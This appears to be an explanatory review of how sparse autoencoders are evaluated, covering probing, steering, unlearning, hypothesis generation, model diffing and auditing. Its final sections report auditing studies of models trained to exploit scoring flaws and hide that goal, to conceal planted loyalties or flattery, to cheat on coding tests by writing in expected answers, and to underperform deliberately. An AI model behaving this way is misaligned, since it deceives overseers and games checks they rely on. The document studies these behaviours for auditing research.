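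If each training example contains only one feature, always at strength 1, the activation's component along f₁ is 1 when the first feature is present and −0.5 when it is absent. A probe for the first feature would put its threshold halfway between, at 0.25. If the first feature then occurs at strength 1 together with the second at strength 2, the activation is (0, 1.74). Its component along f₁ is 0, so the probe misses the first feature. But if strengths can't be negative, the only way to produce this activation from at most two features is to combine the first at strength 1 with the second at strength 2. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation would therefore find both features and their strengths.

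An SAE's encoder doesn't carry out such a search. It estimates every latent in a single step, with weights that suit the combinations it saw in training. Classical sparse coding instead keeps the decoder directions D fixed and looks for the z that minimises

½ ‖x − D z‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

separately for each activation. The algorithm that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use, FISTA, typically starts with every entry of z at zero and improves the values over many steps.

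On synthetic data, this search recovered the features in new combinations almost perfectly when it had the true directions, but it didn't close the gap when it used the directions an SAE had learned. The main problem was therefore the directions, many of which were badly wrong, so a better encoder would not be enough. A classical method of learning directions did better on small problems but also failed when there were many features.

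They also tested real models on the SAEBench probing tasks. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding with learned directions was the only unsupervised method that beat probes on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, they claim only that it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, which doesn't mean that it beat a dense probe. These results support more research on learning better directions, but they don't show that existing SAEs make good classifiers.

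### Positive reports and their baselines

The baseline matters when judging reports of successful SAE classifiers. Gallifant and others found in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related tasks. The SAE probes combined information from many tokens, used all the latents and reduced each latent to on or off. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baseline probes saw only one token. When Kantamneni's group tried the on-or-off step in their own tests, it made the SAE probes worse.

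In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire also reported using SAE probes to detect personal information for the technology company Rakuten. According to Fomin, Goodfire compared activation probes with a language model acting as a judge, on private data. Beating such a judge would show that a model's activations are useful for the task, but not that the SAE adds anything to an ordinary probe.

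*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on SAEs for the Qwen language models, describes a simple classifier for toxic text. For each language, the developers select latents that are active much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and use them as detectors on new text. They emphasise that anyone can trace a positive result to a particular latent, layer and token. A moderator who has to explain decisions may accept some loss of accuracy for this, but measuring the loss still requires a dense probe trained on the same examples.

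Fomin's own comparison is useful because the dense probe had room for improvement on unseen datasets. Fomin collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, then repeatedly trained classifiers on all but one and tested them on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but 0.912 on unseen datasets. The SAE probe's AUC on unseen datasets was only 0.838. The SAE probe used layer 27 and the dense probe used layer 31, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because dense probes were slightly more accurate at layer 27 than at layer 31.

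Fomin also checked whether the classifier's most important latents reflected malicious intent or just the source of a prompt. If w is a latent's weight in the full classifier and w₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight after training without dataset i, then

retention = the lowest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all datasets

If a latent's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.2, so its apparent value depends largely on that dataset. By this measure, 28 to 44% of the top latents were shortcuts of this kind. SAE latents can therefore be the kind of accidental cue that researchers hoped they would help to avoid, though an evaluator can inspect such latents and give them less weight.

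### Choosing the baselines

The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To show that an SAE improves a classifier, the evaluator must compare against a dense probe with the same training examples, the same access to tokens and as much tuning. Comparing the chosen latents with random ones can show whether the choice matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a probe on 20 randomly chosen active latents. It also tests probes on the full activation, on the first principal component alone, and on the activation without that component. Comparing these three shows whether a single dominant direction carries most of the signal.

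The same study chooses the latents separately in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training examples. Choosing them once from all the examples would let the validation texts influence the probe, which would make its validation score too high.

The amount of computation also matters if a classifier has to check everything that a model reads and writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study from Anthropic, found that linear probes resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks about as well as language models specially trained as classifiers. A probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 dimensions needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible compared with running the model. A probe on 16 latents of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE would need about 131,000, because each latent can be calculated separately. A TopK SAE has to calculate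 every latent to find the largest, which takes about a billion operations per token at a width of 131,072. Both kinds of SAE must also be trained before they can be used, while the dense probe doesn't need an SAE.

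## Comparing with other methods for steering and unlearning

Ordinary probes detected concepts better than SAEs did, but an SAE latent also has a decoder direction, which an experimenter can use to change what a model writes. Steering means adding a direction to the activations so that the model brings up a concept or behaves in a certain way. Prompting, fine-tuning and simpler directions can do this too, so an evaluator has to test SAEs against them.

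### Scoring a steered response

If d is a latent's decoder direction and α is the strength, steering replaces each activation x with

x + α d

A variant called clamping fixes the latent's activation at α. If the activation was z, this changes x to x + (α − z) d. Anthropic researchers used clamping in 2024 to make a model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

A steered response can fail by ignoring the concept, by ignoring the user's instruction or by being incoherent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had a language model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and combined the ratings by their harmonic mean:

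overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

Suppose the instruction is "How do I bake bread?", the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, and an evaluator compares two directions at three strengths. The ratings are listed in the order concept, relevance, fluency.

| Strength | Direction A: ratings | Direction A: overall | Direction B: ratings | Direction B: overall |
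|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 80 | 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 |

Direction A seems far better than direction B at a strength of 40, but B seems far better at 80. They tie when each is used at its own best strength. As with probes, the evaluator should choose the strength on some instructions and report the score on others.

The range of steering strengths tested also affects the results. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the latents tested at layer 20 needed more than the highest strength tried, compared with 46% at layer 36. An evaluator who used the same range at both layers might wrongly conclude that nearly half of the latents at layer 36 were useless for steering.

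### AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were Neuronpedia's written labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For the methods that learn from examples, they used GPT-4o mini to help produce 144 labelled examples per concept, for less than one cent.

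The main rivals to SAEs were:

- **Prompting.** A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the user's instruction.
- **LoRA.** This fine-tuning method trains a small number of extra weights on responses that contain the concept.
- **Difference of means.** The direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- **ReFT-r1.** This method, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction that both detects the concept and steers towards it.

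For each concept and steering method, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that worked best on five instructions, and tested it on five others. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in text, including hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
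| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

An overall score above zero must be at least 1, which is what a response rated 1 on everything gets. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered responses scored zero. Difference of means also did poorly, though it beat the SAE on 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. Clamping the latents did worse on average than adding their directions.

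A method's detection score was a poor predictor of how well it steered. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept in the examples raised the SAE's detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve its steering. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words reached an AUC of 0.914.

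The rise in AUC suggests that many of the labels were wrong or incomplete, because the same SAE often had another latent that detected the concept much better. A wrong label puts the SAE at a disadvantage. If a latent labelled "bridges" responds to suspension cables, the SAE will steer the model towards cables, while the other methods are trained on texts about bridges. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels account for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

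The SAEs for the 2B model may also have done worse because they were trained on its base version, while the benchmark steered the chat version. This probably wasn't the main problem, because the SAEs for the 9B model were trained on its chat version and steered no better on average.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Instead of relying on labels, which describe what activates a latent, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure its effect on the output directly:

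1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, calculate p × (1 − r/V).
4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without steering. The result is the output score.

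A latent's output score is about 0.80 if amplifying it makes "hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.80. Arad and colleagues found a latent like this at layer 22 of a Gemma model, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair. A latent at layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school". In general, latents that responded to the tokens they promoted were common in early layers, latents with high output scores were common in late layers, and few latents had both properties.

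Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9B model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
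| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But part of the improvement came from other differences between the two experiments. Within their own experiment, selecting latents multiplied the SAE score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. The other differences account for three quarters of the total rise at layer 31.

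One such difference is the order of averaging. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings for each response and then averaged the results, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the five responses and then combined the averages. Suppose one response is rated 2, 0, 2 and another 0, 2, 2. Both have a combined score of 0, so the first method gives 0. The second method averages the ratings to 1, 1, 2, which combine to give 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. Arad and colleagues also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and matched the instructions to the type of concept, for example maths problems for mathematical concepts. Because of these differences, their SAE scores are not comparable with the published scores for LoRA and prompting.

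The SAE's score of 0.546 covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. The concepts that passed may be easier for every method, particularly because the output score favours latents that promote specific words. The SAE would not help someone who wanted to steer towards an excluded concept.

### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that matched the tags. A latent predicts a tag if it is active on more than a chosen share of a post's tokens. They scored each match with an adjusted F1:

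2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the latent finds, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is. With their settings, w is about 111 for a tag on 10% of posts. If a latent finds 50 of 100 baseball posts with no false alarms, it scores 100/150, or 0.67. A single false alarm lowers this to 100/261, or 0.38, but would hardly change the ordinary F1. The measure therefore favours latents that are active almost only on their topic. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches.

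On the 9B model, the selected latents steered about as well as the published LoRA result for several forums, but worse than prompting. A control group of latents with their original Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so a more lenient test doesn't explain the improvement. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This suggests, in contrast to Arad's results, that latents chosen by what activates them can steer well if the matches are good enough.

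However, Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their own topics, and it might have scored higher on them than on the original concepts. Prompting did, probably because "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatically written labels. On the concept rating alone, the selected latents nearly matched prompting, so most of the remaining gap came from relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and think this makes it less useful in products than in research, where it can test what a latent represents.

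### How much of the gap was poor selection?

Poor selection could explain why the SAEs steered worse than difference of means, and perhaps much of the gap between them and fine-tuning. A more exact estimate isn't possible because neither reply ran every method on the same concepts with the same judge. Prompting's lead is much harder to explain this way, since it persisted after both kinds of selection.

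Choosing latents from examples did not help in AxBench but did help Jørgensen and Hansen. A likely reason is that Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could search over 100,000 latents and many tags for the best pairs. Their result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not whether it has one for a concept that a user chooses. To test this, an evaluator would need to fix the concepts in advance, run all methods on them and count a missing latent as a failure.

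Using one latent per concept may also be too restrictive. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents whose activity correlated best with a behaviour were not the best set for steering across several tasks. Other latents pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe often worked about as well. Feature splitting would produce this result, which suggests adding the related latents to the selection.

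### The unlearning measure

Unlearning is the opposite task: removing knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. The measure in SAEBench follows Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. It uses a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge called WMDP-bio:

1. Record how often each latent is active on a forget set of texts related to the hazardous topic and on a retain set of ordinary Wikipedia articles.
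2. Discard latents that are active on more than a small share of the retain set, either 0.1% or 1%. Of the rest, keep the 10 or 20 that are most often active on the forget set.
3. Whenever one of these latents is active, set it to a negative value: −25, −50, −100 or −200.
4. Measure accuracy on the hazardous questions and on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing.
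5. Repeat for all 16 combinations of settings. Keep those with an accuracy of at least 0.99 on the unrelated questions, and record the lowest accuracy on the hazardous ones.

Suppose one setting lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions to 0.60 and keeps 0.995 on the others, while a second lowers it to 0.35 but keeps only 0.97. The second setting doesn't qualify, so the result is 0.60. Karvonen and colleagues treat higher scores as better, so they presumably report 1 minus this accuracy, or 0.40.

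Both tests use only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which excludes lucky guesses. A model that had forgotten the answers would still get about 25% right by guessing, so the best score to expect from forgetting is about 0.75.

The 0.99 limit is strict but noisy. Farrell and colleagues had 300 unrelated questions for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so the limit would allow three errors. A setting with a true accuracy of 0.98 would pass about 15% of the time. Because the measure is based on the best of 16 settings, the selected setting may have passed by luck.

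The first filter also limited Karvonen and colleagues to one unlearning test set. Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on most of the others, and a test can't measure the loss of knowledge a model never had. A score based on one subject is weak evidence of how well an SAE would remove knowledge of another.

### What the interventions do

Farrell and colleagues first tried a single latent related to evolution and natural selection. On one question, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99 with the latent set to zero. Setting it to about −20 made the model equally confident in a wrong answer. The latent's highest natural activation was about 11, so −20 is a large change in a direction the model would not normally use. Because the model became confidently wrong rather than unsure, the effect looks more like interference than forgetting.

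They then compared groups of latents with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous texts while preserving them on others. Both methods lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by similar amounts. The SAE lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but it seemed to raise the model's loss on general web text less. Which method has fewer side effects therefore depends partly on how they are measured. SAEBench measures them only with the multiple-choice questions.

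Farrell and colleagues tested whether the latents' directions mattered by keeping the original latents as triggers but pushing the activations along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This worked much less well and did more damage on Gemma 2 2B, but on the older Gemma 2B it worked about as well as the original method. An SAE for the older model could therefore get a good score just by detecting the topic and disrupting the model whenever that topic came up.

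Unlearning scores depend heavily on the layer. In the Gemma Scope collection, Karvonen and colleagues found the best scores at earlier layers. At the last layer they tested (19 in the 2B model and 31 in the 9B model), scores were near zero at every width. The model may already have retrieved the answer by then, so suppressing the topic would come too late. Evaluators should therefore compare designs only at the same layer, and a low score at a late layer is weak evidence that an SAE is bad.

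Clamping leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model still contains the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that clamping may still be useful when people can reach a model only through a company's servers, but it gives no protection once someone has the weights and can turn it off.

They concluded that SAEs or the intervention would have to improve a lot to match fine-tuning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports a revised clamping procedure that preserved harmless knowledge better than both RMU and the original method. If changing the procedure can reverse the comparison with RMU, a poor unlearning score may be caused by the clamping rather than the SAE.

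## Testing whether sparse autoencoders help find unknown concepts

The tests of probing, steering and unlearning all began with a concept that someone had already named, such as whether a text mentions a basketball player, or a bridge that a model should talk about. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains why SAEs did badly on them. They think SAEs are much more useful when the task is to find the concept, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline.

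A concept can be "unknown" here even if the researcher understands it. For example, they may understand surprise well but not know that it is the answer to the question. An SAE reduces an endless range of possible answers to a list of latents, which a computer can search for the ones that fit.

Faulty latents also do less harm in this kind of work. A latent that misses half the cases of a concept is a poor detector, but it may still lead a researcher to the right idea. The researcher can then label the data for the concept directly and check the idea without the SAE.

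### A distinction drawn after the results

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction by sorting existing results. One of their two main examples of success is a hypothesis-generation study by the same five authors. The other is by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyme. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme. Interventions supported this explanation, but only a comparison could show whether another method would also have found the planning.

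Nanda had said something similar earlier, when he and Marks discussed Google DeepMind's negative results. He said that most of the appealing uses of SAEs were in discovery, but he considered this a weaker claim than the original hope of a complete and precise list of concepts. Another participant doubted that SAEs suggest hypotheses better than black-box methods, which don't need access to a model's activations. Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, so he would not accept discovery as a substitute for the rest.

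The position paper's claim became more cautious. Its 2025 title, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still cites, ended with "not to act on known concepts". The ICML version has a shorter title and acknowledges that SAEs may also work for known concepts, citing Arad's steering results.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts is a good explanation for why other methods beat sparse autoencoders when the concept is known, since those methods can use labelled examples or a plain instruction. They could still do as well or better when the concept is unknown, because a language model can also read many texts and propose concepts. Testing whether sparse autoencoders have an advantage there requires giving both methods the same discovery task.

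### Scoring hypotheses about headlines

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, ran such a test with a method they call HypotheSAEs. Its SAE has only about 1,000 latents and works on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. The test has five steps:

1. Train the SAE on embeddings of the texts.
2. Predict the outcome, such as clicks, from the latents by a regression with an L1 penalty. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have a weight other than zero.
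3. Show a language model texts that activate each latent strongly and weakly, and ask which concept separates them. Generate three labels and keep the one with the best F1.
4. Have a language model mark which held-out texts contain each concept. The SAE plays no part from here on.
5. Predict the outcome from all 20 sets of marks together, and count the concepts whose weights are statistically significant.

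The size of each effect is its separation score:

separation = average outcome with the concept − average outcome without it

The headlines came from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors one of two headlines for the same article. The task was to predict which headline got the higher click rate, with 8,800 pairs for training and 4,400 held out. One hypothesis was that headlines do better if they refer to being surprised, shocked or unprepared. Suppose a quarter of headlines do this and win 62% of the time, while the others win 46%. The difference is 0.16, which is the separation Movva and colleagues report. This concept alone would then predict the winner with an AUC of only 0.56.

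With 20 hypotheses, some may look significant by luck. The study therefore requires a p-value below 0.0025, which is the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by 20. If all 20 hypotheses are useless, the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%.

The other two data sets were restaurant reviews labeled with star ratings and US Congress speeches labeled with the speaker's party. The costs are for the data set of speeches.

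| | Source of the concepts | Headlines: significant out of 20 | All data: significant out of 60 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE latents that predict the outcome | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Neurons of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model's guesses from examples | 3 | 20 | $11.02 |

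Movva and colleagues allowed each rival method up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own, HypotheSAEs. NLParam and HypoGeniC were still limited to 20,000 training texts, because they label every text for every hypothesis. That limit covered all the headlines but only part of the 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speeches, so the headlines give the fairest comparison. Even there, HypoGeniC was at a disadvantage because it proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o mini, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o.

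The held-out check in steps 4 and 5 is necessary because a label can be much less predictive than its latent. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that the sizes of the two separations differ by at most

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the concept and without the latent)

Suppose a latent has a separation of 0.20, its label matches it with precision 0.90 and recall 0.85, and the concept and the latent are each absent from 90% of texts. Then δ is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17, and the label's own separation could be as low as 0.03.

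They also ran a test with known answers, using Wikipedia articles whose outcome depended on membership in five topics. HypotheSAEs found two of the topics exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*, and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed New York State routes when the topic was roads in the north-eastern United States.

### True, new and useful

A statistically significant hypothesis may only repeat what researchers already know. To test for novelty, the evaluator can include earlier findings in the same regression. Five hypotheses from a previous study of the headlines predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, and 33 were significant. Of those, 28 stayed significant after they controlled for 300 phrases already known to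 be typical of one party.

The usefulness of the hypotheses is harder to measure. On the restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than HypotheSAEs (77.5% against 75.5%), but partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which just restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs gave more specific hypotheses, such as ones about food poisoning and dishonest business practices. However, six of its 15 significant hypotheses were about bad service or rude staff, so a researcher would get fewer than 15 separate ideas.

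A hypothesis that passes the held-out test may still be misleading. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker that HypotheSAEs found was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation of 0.30. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pattern depends on which party has the majority and reverses in other sessions. All of Movva's speeches, including the held-out ones, came from the Congress of 2005–07, when Republicans had the majority, so the test could not detect this. BERTopic's list contains much the same mistake.

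This limits the claim that a researcher can catch a bad latent's errors later. Labelling the data again confirms that a concept correlates with the outcome, but doesn't show why. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this by taking account of other variables when selecting latents, but the researcher still has to think of the right variables. Upworthy's random assignment rules out differences between audiences, but headlines that mention surprise may differ from their rivals in other ways. A new experiment that changed only the mention of surprise would be more convincing.

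Sengupta and colleagues built a system without an SAE. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, and another chooses controls, runs the statistical tests and reports the results so the first can revise it. They report that the system found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods. Data scientists who reviewed the results judged fewer than 5% to be false discoveries, compared with 20 to 25% for earlier methods. Professors rated 88% of a sample of 25 hypotheses as moderately or strongly novel and 70% as worth pursuing. Expert ratings like these come closer to measuring usefulness than a count of significant results does. The developers made these comparisons themselves, but the results are still a reason to doubt that SAEs have a lasting advantage in this task.

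### Finding differences between models

An SAE can also help compare two models by their outputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) runs both models' answers through a third model, the reader, and records which of the reader's SAE latents are active in each answer. The latents whose frequencies differ most between the two sets of answers suggest how the models differ. Because the method uses only the reader's activations, it works even when the compared models' activations are unavailable, but it provides no direct evidence about their internal features.

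The same latents can reveal unexpected correlations in a collection of texts. Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly latents i and j go together by

NPMI = ln(p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))) / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts on which latent i is active, and p(i, j) is the share on which latents i and j are both active. If each latent is active on 10 of 1,000 texts and both are active on five, their NPMI is 0.74. A value of 0 means no connection, and 1 means they always occur together. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers keep only pairs whose labels differ in meaning.

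They tested this by hiding 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the planted correlations. A language model given the same texts found the correlations only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. In comparisons of real models, the SAE found larger differences on average than two methods that used only language models, and those methods cost two to eight times as much.

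Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated the comparison with a better language-model method and different scores. They object that the size of a difference mixes up how often a behaviour occurs and how reliably it points to the right model. If frequency is the share of prompts on which either model shows the behaviour more strongly, and accuracy is how often this is the predicted model, then

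difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour scores 0.10 if it appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model. It also scores 0.10 if it appears on every prompt but identifies the right model 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

The two methods did about equally well when scored separately for frequency and accuracy on unseen prompts. The SAE method tended to find small details, while the language-model method described behaviour. For example, when a new version of a Gemini model used more tables, the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

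Neither method found the secret of another model, which Cywiński and others had trained to assume that its user was a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the test prompts, so a method that uses only the answers could not detect it. Kempf and colleagues knew about this failure only because they already knew the secret. For ordinary models, their scores cover only the differences that a method reports, since nobody knows how many it missed.

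### Auditing a model with a planted secret

An auditing game can reveal missed discoveries because its organisers plant something to find. For a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it.

SAE methods at first seemed the best approach to this task, but Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was also a good baseline. He took this mainly as evidence that understanding training data without interpretability methods is easier than he had realised. The result weakens the case for needing an SAE, at least when the investigator has the training data.

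A human game is also a poor way to measure one tool's contribution, because a team that knows the secret can't play again without the SAE. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using a language-model agent as the investigator, since it starts each run with no memory of the last. The investigator is tested on versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour was trained in four different ways, giving 56 models.

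The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the audited model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Two other black-box tools that used helper models reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

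SAEs helped little, whichever kind of training the model had received. For 50 general prompts, the SAE tool listed the 50 most active latents at each token, except where a filter found that the latents had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case where the tool helped. For a model opposed to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 without the SAE and in eight with it, after seeing latents about AI governance and criticism of government. But with each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. This model was also among the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how much the SAE helps.

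Goodfire trained the SAE for the original Llama model, so it may lack latents for whatever the later training added. Jiang and colleagues, who used a Goodfire SAE for the same model and layer, note that the company had removed many latents for harmful concepts, which an auditor looking for harmful behaviour may need. AuditBench is therefore better evidence about this SAE and this way of presenting its latents than about SAEs in general.

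### Why a benchmark can't settle the question

Success depends on the investigator as well as the tool. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigating agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it to narrow as agents improve. A stronger investigator might therefore change the ranking of the tools, and might also need them less.

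The results depend just as much on how the experimenters plant the secret. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. For the hardest group, which learned from conversations and was trained more strongly not to confess, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that this kind of narrow training leaves traces that are easy to read. Real problems may develop more diffusely, so they could be harder to find. On the other hand, the paper cites a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, so a tool that seems unnecessary for one kind of secret may be necessary for another.

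A planted answer also makes the task less like discovery. The agent knows there is something to find, and it can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has a problem, and has to investigate every false lead. Adding models with no planted behaviour would measure false alarms, and collecting ten guesses from an agent that never spoke to the model would show how often an agent can succeed by guessing alone. The Llama model may also have quirks that nobody planted, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it.

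Natural discoveries avoid these problems, but they can't give us a success rate. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to search the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model, and found that math prompts in a particular format make the model write "I hope it is correct". Nobody had planted this quirk, and anyone can check it by running the model. But to judge the SAE, we would also need to know how many other quirks it missed and whether a language model with the same budget would have found this one.
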